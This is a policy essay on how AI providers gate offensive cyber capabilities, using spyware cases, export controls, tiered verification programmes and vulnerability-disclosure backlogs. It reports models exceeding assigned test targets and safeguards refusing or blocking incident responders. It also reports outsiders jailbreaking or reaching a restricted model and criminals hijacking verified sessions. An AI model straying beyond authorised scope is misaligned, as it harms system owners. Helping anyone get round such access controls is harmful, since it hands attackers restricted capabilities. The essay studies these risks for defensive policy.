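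WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for allegedly sending malware to about 1,400 devices. In late 2024 the district court found NSO liable. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to JURIST's *US jury orders NSO Group to pay WhatsApp $168M in damages*. Five months later Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to just over $4 million, nine times the compensation, because the law limits the ratio between the two.

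Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). She noted that NSO had repeatedly designed ways around WhatsApp's defences and built Pegasus to be undetectable, so WhatsApp could not anticipate every route NSO might take (Courthouse News). She refused to extend the ban to Facebook and Instagram, which share WhatsApp's parent company.

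NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Access Now and ten other civil-society groups backed WhatsApp in a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) filed with the appeals court in May.

The reduced award is unlikely to deter a company like NSO by itself. One newspaper, citing anonymous sources, reported that Saudi Arabia alone had paid NSO $55 million, more than 12 times what the company now owes WhatsApp. The injunction matters more because it bars the company from an app that many targets use, but it came six years after WhatsApp sued.

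NSO argues that it is not responsible for how customers use its products. That defence suits a company that has no role after the sale, but court filings unsealed in November 2024 describe something closer to a hosted service. According to WhatsApp's lawyers, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system installed the spyware. The filings also show that NSO had by then disconnected ten customers for abuse, so it could stop customers who misused the spyware.

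### The insider at Trenchant

Trenchant had few buyers to vet. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors said the company's exploits were meant only for the US government and its allies. Trenchant's general manager, Peter Williams, stole at least eight exploits or exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero.

Williams would have passed almost any background check. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) recounts that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. His buyer promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and SecurityWeek puts his employer's losses at $35 million. He also reportedly blamed one of the company's developers for a leak and fired him, which suggests that a senior insider who steals exploits may also be able to steer the investigation.

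In February 2026 a federal court sentenced Williams to seven years and three months in prison. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero the same day (Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*). It is still unclear which tools Williams sold and whether the broker knew who he was, according to ClearanceJobs (2026).

Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that Williams's lawyer said his client had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm". Even if Williams believed that, he had no control over what the broker's clients did next, and an exploit can't be recalled once it is sold.

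### Export controls and the Pall Mall Process

Governments have tried to limit this trade through export controls. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states voluntarily coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods, and each applies them through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which roughly means software designed to evade detection or defeat a device's protections in order to take data or run outside instructions. The new controls covered systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

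Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. A researcher in Berlin might have needed an export licence to email an exploit to a software maker in California, but would not have needed one to publish it, because the arrangement exempts information in the public domain. The rule therefore risked penalising coordinated disclosure while leaving public release, the more dangerous option, unrestricted.

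The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. Google responded that it might need tens of thousands of licences, and the department withdrew the proposal after receiving more than 260 comments. HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of how Japan applied the controls. Such contests pay researchers for flaws and report the flaws to the products' makers.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, which fixed the worst of the problem they had created with the controls four years earlier. The United States adopted the controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022, along with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies send controlled security tools to most countries without applying for a licence, with tighter limits for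 many government buyers. Exporters can't use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's authorisation.

Export controls have had modest effects on spyware. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, but only after the leak. Israel follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists without being a member, and its defence ministry licensed NSO's sales. A licence is a weak safeguard if the government issuing it sees spyware exports as useful for diplomacy. Publicity seems to have influenced Israel and the United States more than the control lists had. After the Pegasus Project, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for spyware exports from 102 to 37, and the United States restricted American companies from supplying NSO.

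Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. More than twenty states backed its voluntary code of practice in 2025. Under the code, governments should oversee their own use of these tools, control exports and use their purchasing power to reward responsible companies. This is sensible because governments are the main customers. But the code has no inspectors or penalties, and Israel did not sign the 2024 declaration that launched the process. So far the process has produced a common standard for criticising governments, which is useful but doesn't prevent sales.

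Export rules for software don't fit hosted AI models well, because the customer receives answers, not a copy of the model. A government can still act against a hosted model directly, as the US did in its 2026 directive on Anthropic's models.

### Lessons for an AI provider

Identity verification would not have prevented the abuses of Pegasus, because NSO's customers were the government agencies they claimed to be. An AI provider should therefore not rely on identity checks alone, and it should monitor government customers as it does others. Lbath and colleagues found that providers' identity checks have had no measured effect on misuse so far, though that doesn't mean the checks are useless.

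NSO also had a financial incentive to keep suspect customers. By its own figures, it lost an average of more than $20 million for each of the five customers it cut off, and it had only about 60. A company with so much to lose will be tempted to accept a weak explanation from a customer. Most AI providers lose almost nothing by closing an ordinary account, so they have little excuse for keeping a customer they have good reason to suspect. A very large contract creates the same temptation NSO faced, so the people who sold it should not decide whether to suspend the customer.

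A provider that sells through a reseller is in Netragard's position, so it should require the reseller to identify its users and should be able to suspend individual users. A provider that can't get those terms should keep its riskier capabilities out of the deal.

The Williams case applies most directly to staff who can run a model without its safeguards or copy its weights. A provider should keep that group small, log what its members do, and have someone outside their chain of command investigate any leak.

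The 2013 Wassenaar controls defined danger by the kind of technology. This restricted defenders too, because an exploit looks the same whether it is going to the software's maker or to a spy agency. AI providers repeated the mistake this July when their safeguards blocked Hugging Face's incident responders, nearly nine years after the Wassenaar members had written an exemption for incident response. The test in the American licence exception is better because it depends on whether the system's owner has agreed. A provider can ask for evidence of that agreement before granting a higher access tier.

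Spyware companies can reasonably refuse doubtful buyers by default. Pegasus exists to break into phones, so refusing such a buyer mainly harms a few legitimate investigations. A general AI model is mostly used for other things, and even its security customers are mostly defenders, so the same default would leave many security flaws unfixed. Refusing by default makes more sense for a model that a provider has specially trained for offensive work.

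NSO had 60 customers, so it could have assigned several people to each one and studied every target the customers chose. A large AI provider has too many customers to do the same.

Unlike a broker, an AI provider may also acquire zero-days unintentionally, when its own model finds them during testing or while serving customers. The low rediscovery rate that RAND found once gave governments an argument for keeping such flaws secret. That argument is now much weaker for widely used software, since someone with a similar model may find the same flaw within days. A provider that finds a flaw in its own research should report it promptly to the software's maker and should not sell it or save it for later.

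## Verifying customers and granting access in tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve some help for trusted customers, and each has built an application process for security professionals, with stricter requirements for higher tiers. Both check fairly thoroughly who an applicant is, but they rely much more on the applicant's word about whether a target's owner has agreed to a test.

### Applying to Anthropic

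Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes Claude's cyber safeguards for vetted security professionals. It had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic introduced three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three include Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had previously given only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing.

Suppose a penetration-testing firm with four employees wants Claude to write exploits for its contracts. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, the owner of the firm's account applies once for everybody. The owner shows a passport or other government photo ID, takes a live selfie if asked, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The owner also describes the team's work and how the team will use Claude.

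The firm then has to vouch for its own security. Red Team Access, the tier it wants, requires logins that resist phishing, devices and accounts that the firm controls, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks, and new API keys (passwords that programs use to reach a hosted model) at least every seven days. These rules matter because a criminal who steals an approved account gets everything the tier allows. Anthropic's software enforces some of the rules, such as key expiry, but Anthropic seems to take the firm's word for the background checks.

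Next the firm needs evidence that it really does this work. An established firm can offer a single item in its own name, such as an accreditation from the testing body CREST, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these must supply all of the following:

- business registration at least a year old
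- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand is currently slowing reviews. If the firm qualifies for the tier below, it can use that tier while it waits. If Anthropic rejects the application, the firm can apply again after seven days.

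Once approved, the firm may by default use the programme only on its own code, products and infrastructure, which are a small part of a testing company's work. To use it for clients, the firm needs separate approval for each service it sells, and Anthropic aims to decide on those in about a week. The firm's own staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may receive only finished work such as a report, never Claude's raw output. A company officer has to sign off. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products built on Claude, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

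Anthropic can remove the firm for serving clients without approval. It can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that exceeds its tier's user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Every administrator counts as a user.

### What each tier allows

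| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Offensive testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence beyond identity | A description of the security work | Accreditation, or proof of a working test team | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that the Red Team tier blocks |
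| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None set |

A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must show that it runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug-bounty programme at least 12 months old. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks government red teams for the same confirmation. Its lists of requirements for testing firms don't include this confirmation, even though those firms attack other people's systems. The agreement that firms sign before serving clients may cover this.

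No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with stated malicious intent. Some honest testers will lose work because of the ban on denial-of-service attacks, since companies pay to learn whether their websites can survive a flood of traffic. The ban on requests with stated malicious intent catches only criminals who reveal that intent.

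Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic says most infrastructure operators don't need this tier because Defense Access covers most of the work of protecting a grid.

Two days is a reasonable target for Defense Access in normal times, but incident responders in Hugging Face's position need an answer within hours.

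### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By May it had three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how they differ. When a user asked for a proof-of-concept exploit of a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, but the same model with trusted access wrote one. When the user asked the model to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, wrote a tool to do it and tried the tool on a local test service.

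The second request named a website but included no evidence that the owner had agreed. In effect, OpenAI's approval of the customer took the place of that evidence.

OpenAI launched Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme, in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the separate filters around OpenAI's general models for approved defensive work, such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red added models specially trained for security, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for work such as exploit validation and penetration testing.

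OpenAI measured how often its models responded to advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, bypassing a login, or gaining more rights on a machine than an account should have.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to these requests. It removes the filters but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model still turns down nearly all such requests. Blue presumably helps much more with routine defensive work, which this test didn't cover. A customer with Red and the newer cyber model gets an answer about 48 times as often as one with Blue.

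Approval doesn't guarantee help. Customers whom OpenAI had vetted for GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model, could still expect refusals on more than two in five of these requests, and OpenAI says security researchers complained.

OpenAI designed the test itself, and the results measure how many requests a model completes, not how well it does the work. On a separate OpenAI test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model. OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Still, customers seem to value it. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's announcement that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

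OpenAI has changed the programme several times since August. Red is for organisations. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and at least one physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. OpenAI no longer relaxes its safeguards for Blue customers on its strongest general models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers who want fewer refusals have to use a less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Anthropic instead offers Mythos in every tier and varies what customers may do with it.

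In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, initially for a select group within Red. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, customers need separate approval to use it and by default must connect from approved networks. Critical infrastructure defenders get a separate Red group. OpenAI also trained the model to stay within the targets that a researcher sets. In a test that surrounded the assigned target with easy but forbidden ones, GPT-5.6-Cyber went outside the assigned target in 5.51% of runs, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and in none when safety instructions were added.

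This training addresses the failure behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but it helps less against a customer who lies about which systems are in scope.

The two companies take similar approaches to client work. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members to use their access for customers and runs a separate partner programme for that. In August it let companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

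Riley notes that Google put vetted defenders first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, but he doesn't describe a system of tiers like the other two.

### How much a credential reduces the risk

Verification works only if attackers find the evidence much harder to produce than defenders do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 people want more help from a model and 1,000 of them are attackers, so the odds that any one person is an attacker are 1 to 99. The provider asks for a credential that 60% of defenders and 1% of attackers can produce. It admits 59,400 defenders and 10 attackers, and the odds that an admitted person is an attacker fall to 1 to 5,940.

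The odds are now sixty times better because 60% divided by 1% is 60. The improvement would be the same whether attackers made up a tenth of the applicants or a thousandth.

But the restricted tier is also more dangerous. If an attacker does one unit of harm with the ordinary model and a hundred with the restricted tier, expected harm rises from 10 units per thousand users to about 17, even though a much smaller share of the users are attackers. As long as attackers are rare, expected harm rises whenever the tier multiplies an attacker's harm by a larger factor than the credential improves the odds.

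| | Attackers | Defenders | Harm per attacker | Total harm | Harm per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Tier with one credential | 10 | 59,400 | 100 | 1,000 | 16.8 |
| Tier with a second check | 1 | 47,520 | 100 | 100 | 2.1 |
| Tier with monitoring | 10 | 59,400 | 10 | 100 | 1.7 |

Harm per user can mislead, because a provider could lower it just by admitting more defenders while the same ten attackers did the same damage. Total harm depends on how many attackers gain access and what each can do. Here ten attackers in the tier do as much harm as all 1,000 did with the ordinary model.

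Even if opening the tier increases attackers' harm, it is worth doing if the average defender uses the tier to prevent more than their share of the increase. The ten attackers would have done 10 units of harm anyway, so the tier adds 990, or a sixtieth of a unit for each of the 59,400 defenders. Asking applicants what work they do is a good idea because someone who fixes flaws in widely used software probably prevents far more harm than that, while someone who applied out of curiosity probably doesn't prevent that much.

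The provider can reduce the harm by adding a second check. If 80% of the remaining defenders and 10% of the remaining attackers pass it, only one attacker is left, but the provider also turns away another 11,880 defenders. Monitoring that stops each attacker after a tenth of the damage cuts the total harm by the same amount and turns nobody away. It has drawbacks, particularly for privacy, and it won't help if the worst damage comes from the first answer. Even so, a provider should usually improve its monitoring before it adds more verification checks.

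### Credentials that criminals can have

The 1% in the example is an average over all attackers. The most capable attackers may be much more likely to have the credential, since many credentials are evidence of skill.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who may have had a record of earning bug bounties. The attacker belonged to GTG-50014, Anthropic's label for a set of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. The attacker used Claude in an intrusion at a software company and took data from thousands of its customers. The attacker also claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted, and appeared to search other people's bounty reports for information about targets.

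If the claim is true, companies have paid this extortionist through HackerOne, a well-known bounty platform, and an employer might take that record as a sign of honest work. Anthropic's programme is open to bounty hunters, and its advice to applicants mentions links to bounty profiles. For a testing firm, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability can be enough evidence for Red Team Access. These are sensible things to ask for, but they show only that an applicant can find flaws and has reported at least one, not what the applicant did with any others.

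If 30% of skilled attackers had such a record, the credential would only double the odds for that group. Skilled attackers could also do the most with a restricted model.

Anthropic doesn't say that this attacker ever applied for the programme. Applying would have required showing a government ID, which an extortionist would probably be reluctant to do. In this respect an identity check is more useful than a skills check, because it gives the police a name if a customer misuses the access.

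However, criminals have found ways around identity checks. Anthropic reports that one Russian-speaking group, GTG-50020, sent victims to fake verification pages that passed their details to a real service. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the criminals took over the verified session. The group also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic doesn't connect the fake verification pages with its own programme, but it says some groups are trying to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes.

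A thief who takes over an approved account passes every check, so a second credential adds no protection. The security conditions protect better against this kind of theft. A criminal in another country can't copy a physical key, and an API key that expires after seven days limits how long a thief can use it. One stolen key in the GTG-50014 case was in use for about three weeks. The conditions can also shut out honest users, since an individual on OpenAI's programme who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

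An approved insider already has the account, the physical key and the employer's backing. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, would have satisfied every condition of Red Team Access. User limits reduce the number of people who could misuse their access, but 75 is a lot of people to trust, and a tester with a grudge or a debt could do it in an afternoon.

Checking the target would help more than checking the person further. Before each job, an approved team could list the systems it will test, with confirmation from their owner, and the provider could compare the list with the addresses its model actually contacts. Website owners already prove control of a domain to other online services in a few minutes. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions are authorised, but the customer writes that list. The approved networks for GPT-6 Cyber restrict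 where requests come from but not which systems a user can target.

Target checks would sometimes be awkward because cloud addresses change often, some red-team exercises depend on secrecy within the client company, and a list of upcoming tests would attract thieves. A provider could first apply the checks to attacks on systems reachable from the internet, where an unauthorised test does the most damage and ownership is easiest to confirm.

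### Legitimate defenders who are left out

In the invented example, 39,600 honest defenders can't produce the credential. Real defenders in this position are likely to work alone, work for a new or very small firm, or live in a country where the credential is hard to get.

Neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers meant for exploit development. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Claude to confirm that a flaw is real, but a bounty hunter may need a full exploit to show how serious the flaw is. Anthropic sensibly gives small firms an alternative to accreditation. But a consultant who works alone can't meet the requirement for two certified testers, and a firm in its first year can't meet the registration requirement. Either would need something like a vulnerability credit in the firm's name.

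In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) makes the related complaint that restricted access protects companies that can afford compliance contracts, but leaves the independent maintainers of the open-source code those companies depend on to cope with whatever automated tools discover.

The providers have spent money on this problem. In October, Anthropic launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it had earlier promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. O'Shei's complaint is strongest for GPT-6 Cyber, which no individual can apply to use. It is weaker for access in general, because maintainers, who lose less than independent testers,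 mostly need to find and fix flaws in their own code, and the lower tiers allow that.

Access can also depend on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company said it considered an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone would divert the capabilities or compel access. It also took more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The current version leaves these factors out, so rejected applicants have less information about why they were rejected.

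After Pegasus, providers have reason to be cautious about police and intelligence contractors. Judging applicants by country is harder, because a hospital under an authoritarian government needs protection as much as any other, but that government could order it to hand over its account. A provider could let such applicants use the model to analyze attacks and fix known flaws, but not to develop exploits.

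The top tier also gives the US government a say in which foreign organisations may use Claude for this work. A European company that wants to use that tier to test its own grid has to accept an American review of how it does so. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations, both in the United States and abroad. Foreign governments will probably still want an alternative, if only because American policy may change while they rely on the tool.

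Verification errors leave some defenders without access. This summer OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. At that time OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. Some applicants can now try again, but support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

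A provider has good reason to keep some details secret, since a fraudster could use a detailed explanation to work out what to change. But this doesn't justify refusing to review a decision, because the provider can have a person review the case, with the power to reverse the decision, without disclosing its fraud checks.

### Privacy and who gets to decide

Applicants also give up privacy to get access. They hand over identity documents, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance to get Claude without its filters. The trade is fair if the provider uses the data only for safety, since a security team's conversations can also reveal the methods it relies on to earn its living.

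In late October, OpenAI upset its members by telling them that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share it. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that some feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

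That is the right policy, but the original message didn't make it clear. A provider should put the limit in its contract with approved users. Those users have little bargaining power, because few other companies offer a comparable model and each would want its own set of documents.

Verification and tiered access give a few companies considerable influence over who can work in security. Axios has called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers". OpenAI says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, which is reassuring. But one of its criteria is the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large, well-known company can demonstrate much more easily than a newcomer.

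The providers also sell security products. Anthropic's Claude Security scans customers' code with Mythos, while a rival that wanted to let its own customers prompt Mythos directly couldn't yet apply for access. This restriction has a sound safety reason, since Anthropic can't vet another company's customers, but it also protects Anthropic's product. Cobalt Strike's previous owner drew similar criticism for refusing to sell to security vendors.

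Someone has to make these decisions, and the provider has the account data and bears some of the responsibility for mistakes. But it doesn't need to decide alone who counts as a professional. Anthropic already accepts the judgement of bodies such as CREST, and it could give more weight to national response teams and established open-source foundations, which know many of the people formal accreditation misses. Both companies could also publish how many applications they approve and refuse, by tier, country and size of organisation, so that outsiders can see whether small and foreign defenders are getting access.

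## Giving defenders access first, and withdrawing a model

A provider has to decide whether to release a model before it can sort customers into tiers. It can keep the model to itself, give only selected defenders access for a while, or sell it to everyone on the same day.

Withholding the model stops customers from misusing it, but also keeps anyone outside the company from using it to fix flaws. The protection ends when another developer releases an equally capable model. Selling to everyone gives a small hospital the same access as a large bank, but it also lets attackers move first. One person can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a repair has to come from the software's maker and reach every machine that runs it.

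Releasing a model to defenders first works if they fix many flaws before attackers get a comparable model, so the choice of defenders matters. A browser maker that fixes one flaw protects everyone who uses the browser, including people the provider would never have vetted, while a hospital with the same access can mostly protect only itself. It therefore makes sense to start with the makers of widely used software, even though this favours large companies over their smaller rivals.

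### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access first with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release, so it offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, count 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

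Foreign governments and companies wanted access too. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other press accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. By mid-June the programme had about 200 members, according to SC Media.

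In April, outsiders also got around the restriction and reached the model using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

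Anthropic published few details, because more than 99% of the flaws it had found by April had no patch yet. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that the company was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and partly agreed with Schneier. It treated developing exploits and finding vulnerabilities as separate abilities. On an index of exploit development that combined about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some people had thought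 the two models equal because they were looking at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one partners received.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better.

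If Epoch AI is right, the main reason to restrict Mythos Preview was its ability to write exploits. Much of the benefit to defenders may have come from the accompanying money and attention, which a provider can also provide alongside models already on sale.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The software industry's usual convention is to publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. This schedule suits a researcher who finds a few flaws a year. Anthropic reports that by 22 May it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

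People at Anthropic or an outside security firm then reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

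The backlog has grown since then. A message on an Openwall mailing list recorded the figures on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day, so the number of flaws without a known patch roughly tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The situation is probably better than these figures suggest, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and many of the reports were recent.

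In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability intelligence, audited Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed flaws about five months into the project. Garrity found more entries withdrawn or marked as duplicates (247) than fixed (202). The dashboard showed 421 patches at the time, which Garrity couldn't reconcile with the 202 fixed entries. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

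Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. This gap casts some doubt on Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview is good at ranking flaws, but it may partly reflect Anthropic's practice of reporting the flaws that look worst first. Any imperfect rater will seem to exaggerate if people check only its highest scores. Whatever the cause, a maintainer who treats every report as urgent will waste time that should go to other flaws.

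OpenAI has a similar backlog. In August it said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel of a popular operating system, each of which could help an intruder gain more rights on a machine. The model had also found at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database. OpenAI said it was working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix them, but didn't name the products. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that outsiders can't see how far this work has got. The announcement also carried some risk, because there are few popular kernels and attackers now know that one of them had hundreds of flaws.

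The time needed to make 400 repairs depends on who makes them. The Linux kernel project recently made more than 800 in a month, but a project with two volunteers could need years. Companies repairing their own code are also quick. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the fact that these companies didn't have to coordinate with volunteers.

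A provider that searches other people's code owes the maintainers more than a list of flaws, because it chose to start the search and each report gives a volunteer work they didn't ask for. It should check each flaw before reporting it (unless the maintainers prefer unchecked reports, as some do), send a tested patch where it can, and report the most dangerous flaws first. It should also protect its own list of unreported flaws, because a thief could use it for attacks, as criminals did with Hacking Team's leaked files.

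Slowing down the reports helps maintainers keep up, but someone with a similar model may find the same flaws in the meantime. Publishing details of a flaw on schedule helps attackers if it is still unpatched. The 90-day deadline exists to put pressure on makers who ignore reports, so applying it strictly to a volunteer who is working through 50 reports makes little sense. In such cases, a provider should extend the deadline and pay for help, but shorten the deadline if attackers start using the flaw.

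### Paying for repairs and helping in emergencies

Most of the funding providers have promised comes as credits for using their models. Credits can pay for drafting and testing patches, but also for finding more bugs, and they don't pay maintainers to review the results. Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, is closer to what maintainers need because it helps them process bug reports. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that a coalition of companies, ideally brought together by the government, should help secure open-source software. Providers would be obvious members because they rely on this software and are adding to its maintainers' work.

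On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it directs the US Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a clearinghouse for finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches. A clearinghouse could spare maintainers duplicate reports from several companies' models, but its collection of unpatched flaws would also be a very attractive target for attackers.

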